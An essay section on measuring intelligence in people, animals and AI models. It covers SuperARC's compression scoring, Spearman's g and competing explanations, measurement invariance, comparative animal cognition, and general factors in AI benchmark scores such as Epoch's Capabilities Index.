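The most recent attempt to turn this theory into a working test is *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* by a team under Hector Zenil of King's College London. The team calls the test "human-agnostic", meaning that it does not use human answers as the standard. It treats understanding as compression. A system that finds a short program that generates some data has picked out what matters in them, and can run the program further to predict what comes next. Zenil told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that compression is "basically the history of science", since scientists replace masses of observations with a few laws.

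Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so the team estimates it from the results of running a very large number of small programs. Strings that many short programs produce count as simple. For longer strings, the team breaks each one into pieces and combines the estimates for the pieces. Ordinary file compression would be easier, but *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that such methods detect statistical repetition and give only weak evidence about whether a short program can generate a string. For instance, file compression finds no pattern in the digits of pi, even though a short program generates them.

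In the main test, the team gave large language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that reproduced each one. Some correct answers just printed the sequence. Others listed the positions of the 1s, and the rest did neither, which the team took as a sign of real abstraction. The score is

*φ* = *δ*<sub>1</sub>*ρ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ*<sub>2</sub>*ρ*<sub>2</sub>/10 + *δ*<sub>3</sub>*ρ*<sub>3</sub>/100,

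where *ρ*<sub>1</sub>, *ρ*<sub>2</sub> and *ρ*<sub>3</sub> are the shares of answers that show abstraction, list positions and print the sequence. Each *δ* is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the formulas are simpler relative to the sequences. Wrong answers score nothing.

The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1. It reproduced every sequence, but always by listing positions. Claude 3.5 got 80% of its answers wrong but still scored 0.033, because 6% of its answers showed abstraction. DeepSeek printed every sequence and scored 0.007. Several newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, got every answer wrong and scored 0. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models rely on patterns from their training data and that newer versions are often worse at abstraction than earlier ones.

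Those scores depend heavily on the divisors 10 and 100. Without them, DeepSeek would score 0.710, GPT-4.5 would score 0.419 and Claude 3.5 would score 0.087, so DeepSeek would move from last of the three to first. The team chose these weights to reward abstraction over copying, which is reasonable because printing a sequence shows no insight into it. The scores were stable across random samples of the sequences, but this doesn't test whether they are stable under other weights.

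The zeros are also hard to interpret, because copying each sequence would have scored more than 0, and the newer models can surely copy a short string. They may have tried to find real formulas and failed, or misunderstood the task. Models did much better on sequences of whole numbers. The team attributed this to memory of well-known sequences and left those results out of the main score.

The team's own method of finding short programs ranks first with a perfect 1.000, "by design", because the test uses the same method to measure complexity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* warns that using one statistical compressor to validate another can be circular, and a similar worry applies here. The perfect score is therefore not independent evidence that the method is more intelligent than a language model.

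Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC and have no social intelligence or common sense. A system with a low score may still do impressive work. Nautilus reports that a few months before the interview, an amateur researcher used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years, and that the AI supplied the main logical breakthrough. Zenil says the systems behind such results are no longer just language models, because they also use symbolic tools of the kind he recommends.

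SuperARC does not place people and AI on one scale either, because its published ranking contains no human scores. Its developers say they do not necessarily expect people to do well, though they believe people could in principle solve the problems given unlimited time.

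## Correlations among test scores in people and other animals

An overall ranking is easier to defend when those who do well at one task also tend to do well at the others, because the weight given to each task then matters less. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern among preparatory-school boys when he compared their examination results with their musical ability and their pitch discrimination, or how finely they could tell two tones apart. The correlations among the six measures were all positive, from 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Psychologists have since found the same pattern, called the positive manifold, in all sorts of mental tests.

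### From correlations to g

Spearman concluded that all these activities draw in varying degrees on some common "Function (or group of Functions)". In the simplest version of his idea, a person's standardised score on test *i* is

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*g* + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Here *g* is the general factor, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on *g*), and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is whatever affects that test alone. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings.

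Spearman's figures provide a rough check. If the model is right, dividing a subject's correlation with English by its correlation with music should give the same result for every subject, namely the ratio of English's loading to music's. The results are 1.24 for classics, 1.18 for French, 1.25 for mathematics and 1.35 for pitch discrimination, which are fairly close for a sample of 22 boys.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. The correlations among tests need not be very high to produce this result. If ten tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first principal component (the weighted total that captures the most variance) accounts for (1 + 9*r*)/10 of the variance, or 55% when *r* is 0.5.

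If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of 0.5 put a randomly chosen pair of people in the same order two thirds of the time. With ten such tests, one of the pair does better on all ten only about 18% of the time, so dominance leaves most pairs unranked. Totals agree much more often. If one examiner gives double weight to the first five tests and another gives double weight to the last five, their totals will put about 94% of pairs in the same order, compared with 80% if the tests were uncorrelated. For people who take the same tests, a single score can therefore be a good approximation even though no set of weights is uniquely correct.

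Abilities also form clusters. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three layers. Floyd (2013) describes the layers as running from narrow, specialised abilities through broader ones to *g*. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) lists associative memory as a narrow ability and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) as a broad one. Fluid reasoning usually has a high loading on *g*, and processing speed has a lower one. Two people with the same *g* can therefore have quite different strengths.

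Different sets of tests produce nearly the same *g*, provided that the questions in each set are varied enough. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, gave one group of people three batteries of tests and found that the three general factors correlated almost perfectly. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. All the correlations between the general factors were at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all of very similar kinds.

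### What g predicts

School achievement is the outcome that *g* predicts best. Kaufman (2012) found an average correlation of 0.83 between a general factor in cognitive tests and one in tests of school achievement. The two kinds of test overlap in content, but *g* also predicts results years ahead. A 2007 study by Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English pupils and found that *g* at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in exam results at 16.

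Test scores predict adult outcomes less well. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Tarmo Strenze found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and later income. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.51 in 1998, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022 because they thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers hire only some applicants. At a correlation of 0.31, the higher scorer of two workers does the job better about 60% of the time. Catherine Calvin and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of over a million people and found that each additional 15 IQ points in early life was associated with a 24% lower risk of death during follow-up.

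These figures justify treating *g* as more than an artifact of test design, but they don't show what *g* is, because an index can predict well without causing anything.

### A general factor without a general capacity

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two interpretations of a factor, as a cause of correlated scores or as a summary of them. Readings from several mediocre thermometers correlate because temperature causes them all. An economic index summarises many figures that rise and fall together, but it does not cause companies to succeed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the statistical summary "psychometric *g*" and the supposed cause "psychological *g*". Nearly everyone accepts psychometric *g*, but three rival theories explain it without psychological *g*.

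Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest of these in 1916. In his theory, the mind has many small components, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 independent bonds of equal importance, and each of ten tests uses a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25 bonds, half of what each one uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5. The first component will then account for about 55% of the variance, as in real test batteries. Yet the chance that at least one bond is used in all ten tests is about 9%.

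In the second theory, mutualism, abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason about some problems, for example, and better reasoning helps a child work out what new words mean. Van der Maas and colleagues borrow an equation from ecology. The growth of ability *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is

d*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>/*K*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *a*<sub>*i*</sub> Σ *M*<sub>*ij*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>/*K*<sub>*i*</sub>,

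where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is now a growth rate, *K*<sub>*i*</sub> is the level the ability would reach unaided, and *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when *x*<sub>*i*</sub> equals *K*<sub>*i*</sub> plus the help from the other abilities.

If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.3 in each direction, a child with limits of 4 and 4 ends up with 5.7 in both. A child with limits of 10 and 4 ends up with 12.3 and 7.7, and so is ahead of the first child in the second ability even though their limits for it are the same. If the two limits are uncorrelated across children and have equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 0.55.

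In process overlap theory, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway update Thomson's idea by identifying some of the components. Conway and colleagues describe executive processes, which control attention, as a bottleneck. Many different tests require some of these processes, whereas only verbal tests require verbal processes and only spatial tests require spatial ones. No single process is necessary for every test item.

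In this theory, strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a verbal test item requires both attention and verbal skill, and someone has a 50% chance of meeting the attention demand and a 90% chance of meeting the verbal one. Their chance of answering correctly is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 50%, but improving the chance of meeting the attention demand to 90% would raise it to 81%. Conway and colleagues admit that they have not yet specified which executive processes are involved or how those processes relate to one another.

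### Telling the theories apart

More tables of correlations won't show which of these theories is right. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply identical correlations. The close agreement between general factors from different batteries doesn't help much either. If Thomson was right, two large and varied batteries would sample the same pool of bonds, so their general factors would still agree.

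Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck challenged Thomson's theory, arguing that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should draw on few bonds, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all the findings behind these objections are robust. If the correlations come from abilities strengthening one another over years, as mutualism holds, they should be lower in young children, but Gilles Gignac argued that *g* is stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have disputed his reasoning.

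The most useful experiment would improve one ability and measure the effect on others. A treatment that raised a single underlying *g* should raise every test score in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. If a sampling theory is right, practice should help only with tests that share the practised process. Under mutualism, the benefit should spread gradually, even to abilities that share no process with the trained one. Transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to related skills. Mutualism needs only weak links between abilities to produce a positive manifold, so an experiment would have to be large and long to detect them.

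Researchers have therefore looked for the same effect in ordinary development. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later (2017: *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*). Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the results far better than a *g* model did.

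In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) think that apparent mutual help between abilities may be spurious. Suppose two students have the same reasoning score, but one has a much larger vocabulary. If both tests partly reflect some stable ability, she probably scored below her usual level on the reasoning test and will tend to do better next time. Her vocabulary will seem to have improved her reasoning even if it had no effect. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated data with the same correlations as a recent study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren and fitted five models. One supported mutual help, two gave paradoxical results, one showed no effect, and one fitted well without any direct influence between the abilities. They had earlier raised the same doubt about Kievit's results. The question remains open,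 and van der Maas and colleagues suggest that a common cause, overlapping processes and mutual help may all contribute to the correlations among test scores.

### Differences within one population

Even if *g* has a single cause, it would still not provide a scale for all minds, because it is derived from differences among the people tested. A correlation depends on how far each person is above or below the group's average, so all the correlations would stay the same if everyone gained 50 marks on every test. If everyone in a town had exactly Einstein's abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no *g*, even though everyone there would be highly intelligent.

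An IQ score likewise gives a person's position in a group. Test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the average for people of the same age. Because the scale has no true zero, that score doesn't mean 30% more intelligence than average.

A factor found in one population also gives no basis for ranking a member of another. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so we could extract a general factor of limb length and sensibly rank people by it. But a kangaroo has long hind legs and short arms, so the human correlation gives no reason to place it above or below a person.

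A strange enough mind would cause the same trouble in an intelligence test. Suppose that memory and reasoning correlate at 0.5 in people, and that a machine scores five standard deviations above the human average for memory and five below it for reasoning. Its average is zero, so a combined score would describe it as a perfectly ordinary person. In people with such a correlation, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1, and a gap of 10 would essentially never occur. The combined score is informative about people because their abilities don't come apart that far. (General factors in AI models' benchmark scores have the same restriction in reverse, as they describe differences among the models.)

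### Measurement invariance and rising scores

Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both, so people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. In the simplest case, the expected score is *t* + *aθ*, where *θ* is the ability, and *t* and *a* must be the same in both groups.

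Suppose an arithmetic test consists of word problems in English. At arithmetic ability *θ*, native speakers score 10 + 2*θ* on average and recent immigrants score 7 + 2*θ*. An immigrant with an ability of 1 then scores 9 on average, one mark less than a native speaker with an ability of 0. The test may rank people correctly within each group but wrongly across groups.

This problem can arise even between generations in the same country. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. At that rate, scores rise 30 points in a century, so the average person of 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2000. That is around the usual cut-off for intellectual disability, but few people believe that half the people in 1900 were intellectually disabled.

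Comparing raw scores between generations assumes that the tests still measure the same thing (Beaujean, 2014). Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this assumption for five tests by comparing earlier and later groups of test-takers, and found that it did not hold. Some subtest scores had risen in ways that gains in the underlying abilities could not explain.

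*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) found uneven gains in American children too, using records of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took versions of the same children's test between 1957 and 1999. Full-scale IQ rose by about 3 points per decade, but gains on eight of the eleven subtests were not proportional to their loadings on *g*. Among children with equal general ability, those born ten years later scored the equivalent of 3.25 IQ points higher on Coding, a speeded task of matching symbols, and 3.25 points lower on Vocabulary. The single-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, so some of the unevenness may reflect broad verbal and non-verbal abilities.

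Giangrande and colleagues reject the conclusion that such gains are "hollow". They argue that *g* is not intelligence itself, and that cognitive ability can rise without every part rising equally. That seems right, but it means the difference between two generations is a profile of changes across abilities, which a single number misdescribes. People and AI systems have much less in common than children tested in 1960 and 1990, so invariance between them needs separate evidence. A vocabulary test, for instance, gives some indication of how well people learn partly because hardly anyone has memorised a dictionary.

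### The ladder of species

Much early research on animal learning ranked fish, reptiles, rats, cats, monkeys and humans in ascending order. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this ranking in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969). They traced it to the ancient idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top, and pointed out that evolution produced a branching tree. Monkeys did not descend from cats, nor cats from rats. All these animals have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor, so differences among them do not show the stages through which human intelligence developed.

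Their argument removes an evolutionary reason for putting species in a line, but it doesn't rule out ranking them by performance, just as a family tree doesn't rule out ranking cousins by height. However, Euan Macphail argued in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982) that researchers had no convincing evidence of differences in intellect among vertebrates other than humans. An animal may fail a test because it can't see the stimulus, doesn't want the reward or can't make the required movement. In Uexküll's terms, the task may lie outside its *Umwelt*. Macphail's conclusion was extreme, but like the requirement of measurement invariance, it leaves researchers who claim a difference to show that their test measures the same thing in each species.

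In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published *The Evolution of Self-Control*, the largest attempt to give different species the same test. They tested 567 animals from 36 species on one or both of two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to resist reaching for the visible food through the wall. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched the experimenter move it to another, and had to avoid searching the first. Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to the body.

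Crows and their relatives don't fit the order of species that these results seemed to show, at least in self-control. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows. The ravens got every trial right, and the other two species were correct more than 90% of the time and did about as well as great apes, which have far larger brains. The task may also measure more than self-control. Jayden van Horik and colleagues reported in 2018 that pheasants did better after experience with other transparent obstacles, and that their results on two supposed tests of self-control hardly agreed. A species with experience of transparent objects may therefore outscore another with just as much self-control.

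Results are more uneven when the tests are more varied. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Chimpanzees and children both averaged 68% on problems about space, quantities and causes, and orangutans averaged 59%. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children averaged 74% and both kinds of ape about half that. The children's averages matched or exceeded the apes' on both types of problem, but the size of their overall lead depends on the share of social problems in the battery.

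### General intelligence in animals

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik asked in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017) whether other animals have anything like *g*. They separated the question of whether individuals of the same species who do well on one task do well on others from the question of whether species that excel in one respect excel in others, for which they used a capital *G*. Louis Matzel and colleagues had found such a pattern within a species in 2003, when one factor explained 38% of the variance in how 56 mice performed on five learning tasks. To compare across species, Simon Reader and colleagues in 2011 counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, adjusting for how much each species had been studied. A single component explained about 65% of the variance.

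*G* is a better precedent than *g* for ranking people and machines, because it is based on comparisons between different kinds of mind. It supports a rough order among primates for the behaviours counted. But it describes differences among primate species, just as *g* describes differences among people, and an octopus or a language model need not fit the pattern. *G* can also exist without *g*. Large-brained species might do better than others on every task even if, within each species, skill at one task did not predict skill at another.

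Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that researchers still had to validate this interpretation of the general factor, especially in primates. David Shuker and colleagues objected in a commentary that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, so researchers cannot infer anything from it about how minds work or evolved. Another commentary, by Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues, defended general intelligence as a source of differences between species and tried to explain why a general factor is harder to find when individuals of several species take the same tests.

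Everyday judgements of intelligence may also depend on comparisons within a species. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, observe that pigeons can find their way home from over 100 kilometres away, yet we don't call a pigeon intelligent for this, just as we don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk, because nearly every member of the species can do it. If we don't count a skill as intelligence once everybody has it, "intelligent" is a poor word for comparing species. Pothos and Widdows still think that humans are probably the most intelligent species. They find the difference mainly in achievements such as science. Apart from complex language, they don't attribute it to an ingredient of intelligence that other animals lack.

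### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In one experiment, an ape seemed to beat people at a purely mental task. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University taught three chimpanzee mothers and their three young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the first memory test, described in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), the remaining numerals turned into white squares as soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest one, and it then had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. The young chimpanzees did better than their mothers, and a five-year-old called Ayumu did best.

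Inoue and Matsuzawa then compared Ayumu and his mother, Ai, with university students on a harder version. Five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before squares covered them. Random guessing would get the order right once in 120 attempts. At 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students were right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short to move the eyes around the screen, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed at about 80%. Ai also got worse as the time shortened. The researchers compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery, a detailed visual memory that some human children have and usually lose as they grow up. Matsuzawa later suggested that our ancestors gave up this kind of memory as they acquired language.

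If the result had held up, people would not have dominated chimpanzees on any list of tasks that included this one. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice and reported in 2009 that they matched Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students, who did better than Ayumu, and concluded in 2010 that there was no evidence that chimpanzees have superior spatial memory.

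Four trained people are enough to refute the claim that humans can't do what Ayumu did, but four people and one exceptional chimpanzee are too few to show which species is better on average. Equal practice is also hard to define, because a student already knows the order of the numerals, whereas a chimpanzee has to learn it before the memory test can begin.

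## Correlations among benchmark scores in AI models

Researchers can also treat AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and these correlations are stronger than those among people's test scores.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share their models. Many of the 3,862 models listed there were slight variants of one another, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591. The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All the correlations between test scores were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

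If scores follow a bell curve and ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, then for two models chosen at random, one will beat the other on all ten tests about 38% of the time. For two people, using the human correlation of 0.5, the figure is 18%. A ranking that requires a better score on every test can therefore order a larger share of model pairs than of human pairs, but still less than half.

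Models can show a strong general factor and still perform poorly. On average, these models solved only 18% of a set of primary-school word problems.

The general factor alone also doesn't account for all the correlations among the tests. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities like those in people, but a statistical model with those groups failed. A test of predicting what happens next in everyday scenes, which they had classed as reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 with a test of mathematical reasoning. A single-factor model also fitted poorly. The model that worked had a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of tests.

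The factor is strong partly because the tests were long and all twelve used text. They had a median of 300 questions, so chance affected the scores very little. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was lower, at 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But even on the verbal parts of a standard IQ test, people's scores correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

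Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term, and leave open whether it is intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier argued that a test of intelligence needs novel tasks, and language models may have been trained on material very similar to the tests. Their scores could then reflect achievement, as a history exam score reflects what a pupil has studied. The same doubt can arise about people, whose scores on cognitive and school tests correlate very highly. But pupils in one country study much the same subjects, whereas each developer chooses what to train its model on.

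*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It argues that this partly reflects a weakness in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and proposes a new one meant to test distinct basic abilities.

Other researchers have found more than one factor. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicts as a sign that researchers are using factor analysis before they have suitable data. The method needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble one for people. Finding one factor and finding several may still be compatible, since in Carroll's account of human abilities several broad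 factors sit below a general one.

### Models that improve together

The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019.

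This effect alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose models come out at a steady rate over two years, and scores in mathematics and coding both rise by 20 points a year. Around that trend, each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two scores will correlate at about 0.84 across all the models, even though they are uncorrelated among models released on the same day.

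Krakauer tested how much of the correlation among benchmarks comes from models improving over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from 2019 to 2025, with many gaps. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in those scores. When he measured each score relative to what the model's release date would predict, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share fell to 77%. Shared progress over time therefore explains some, but not most, of the common factor.

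Models still differ in size after the trend is removed. Developers often release a small and a large version of a model together, and the large one usually does better at most things. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. Scores on the factor rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters. Size could produce a general factor without any common capacity if a larger model has room for more separate skills. Thomson's theory of bonds explained the human general factor in a similar way.

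Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. He divided models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks within each, leaving out advanced science. To see what chance could produce, he shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation. The last column gives the share that the first component exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles.

| Release dates | Models | First component's share | Share exceeded in 5% of shuffles |
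|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | Too few models |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest while every laboratory was building larger models in the same way, and weakened as they began to specialise and rely on tools. He warns that four models are too few to establish a second factor, but they are also too few to show that the first one weakened. Even with seven models, shuffled scores reach 64% one time in twenty, and with four they would do so more often. The 64% figure is therefore compatible with either a strong general factor or none.

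His better evidence comes from all five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. But each of those periods included only seven models, and a different seven could easily have given a different result. Test ceilings may also have contributed to the fall. As Krakauer notes, a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near 100%. The small remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations whether or not the models have specialised.

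In all seven analyses he could test, including those for the two middle periods, the first component was larger than chance would explain and the second was not.

### One number for each model

Epoch uses these correlations to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

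1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>).

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability (its ECI), *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

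Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best match the scores. It can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link them. For example, if an old model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and a new one on benchmarks 3 and 4, the scores of a third model on benchmarks 2 and 3 show how much harder benchmark 3 is than benchmark 2.

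The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, such a gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount, about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML. If the formula is right, the ECI is therefore an interval scale, but a differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

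The formula also assumes that all the models can be ranked in a single order. Epoch's method allows only positive slopes, so a model with a higher ECI has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Actual scores can depart from this order, and the larger the departures, the worse the assumption fits.

According to the website Globaia, the highest score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, the top score would have risen from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 to about 167 by November 2026, so the latest score is about 7 points above the trend. But scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch adds data, and Globaia leaves open whether the jump was a one-off.

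The index ranks every model, but small leads mean little, and the data often cannot distinguish neighbouring models. When Claude Fable 5 took first place earlier in 2026, ProPakistani reported that it was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. For a model scoring 50%, a one-point lead corresponds to about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and only two on WeirdML. In a table that Epoch AI published, the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

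Larger differences in score help to predict other results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried to predict METR's results from single benchmarks. The typical benchmark explained 62% of the variation, less than the combined score did. Some benchmarks explained more than the combined score, but each of these comparisons used 13 models or fewer, so this may have been chance.

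### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general dimension is removed. The first component in its analysis accounted for about half the variance and gave all the benchmarks positive weights. That is well below Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because Epoch included more varied benchmarks, some involving video or computer use. Epoch also had to fill gaps in the data with scores from similar models, which tends to make the results look more orderly than they are.

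A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as completing jobs on a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern seemed to match Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

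After removing the general factor (the first component), Krakauer also found that competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53, but arithmetic and science correlated at −0.80. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and he concludes that models gain in some abilities at the expense of others, for example in knowledge at the expense of code.

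That conclusion does not follow from the negative correlations alone, because the method makes them almost inevitable. Removing the general component leaves only how far each score is above or below what the model's overall level predicts. These differences have to balance out, so a model that is above its own level on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks and similar leftover variance, the average correlation has to be −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24. Models that were improving at everything could have produced the same average. The pattern of which benchmarks rise and fall together is more informative, and suggests that models with the same overall score can have different strengths.

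Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some subjects. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to, and less well elsewhere. The mathematics score is therefore the more useful one for choosing a model for mathematics.

### Is there a common capacity?

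Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so any improvement in it raises all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things. The laboratories with the most money and the best engineers would then lead on most benchmarks, and the scores would correlate as they do in the deep world.

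Several aspects of model development would help produce this result. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so two benchmarks may correlate because the same training data helps with both. Developers also know which benchmarks the public watches and can train for them. And many of the models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few originals, whose strengths and weaknesses they inherit. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with three ways of removing near-duplicates, but even 591 distinct models may still come from far fewer originals.

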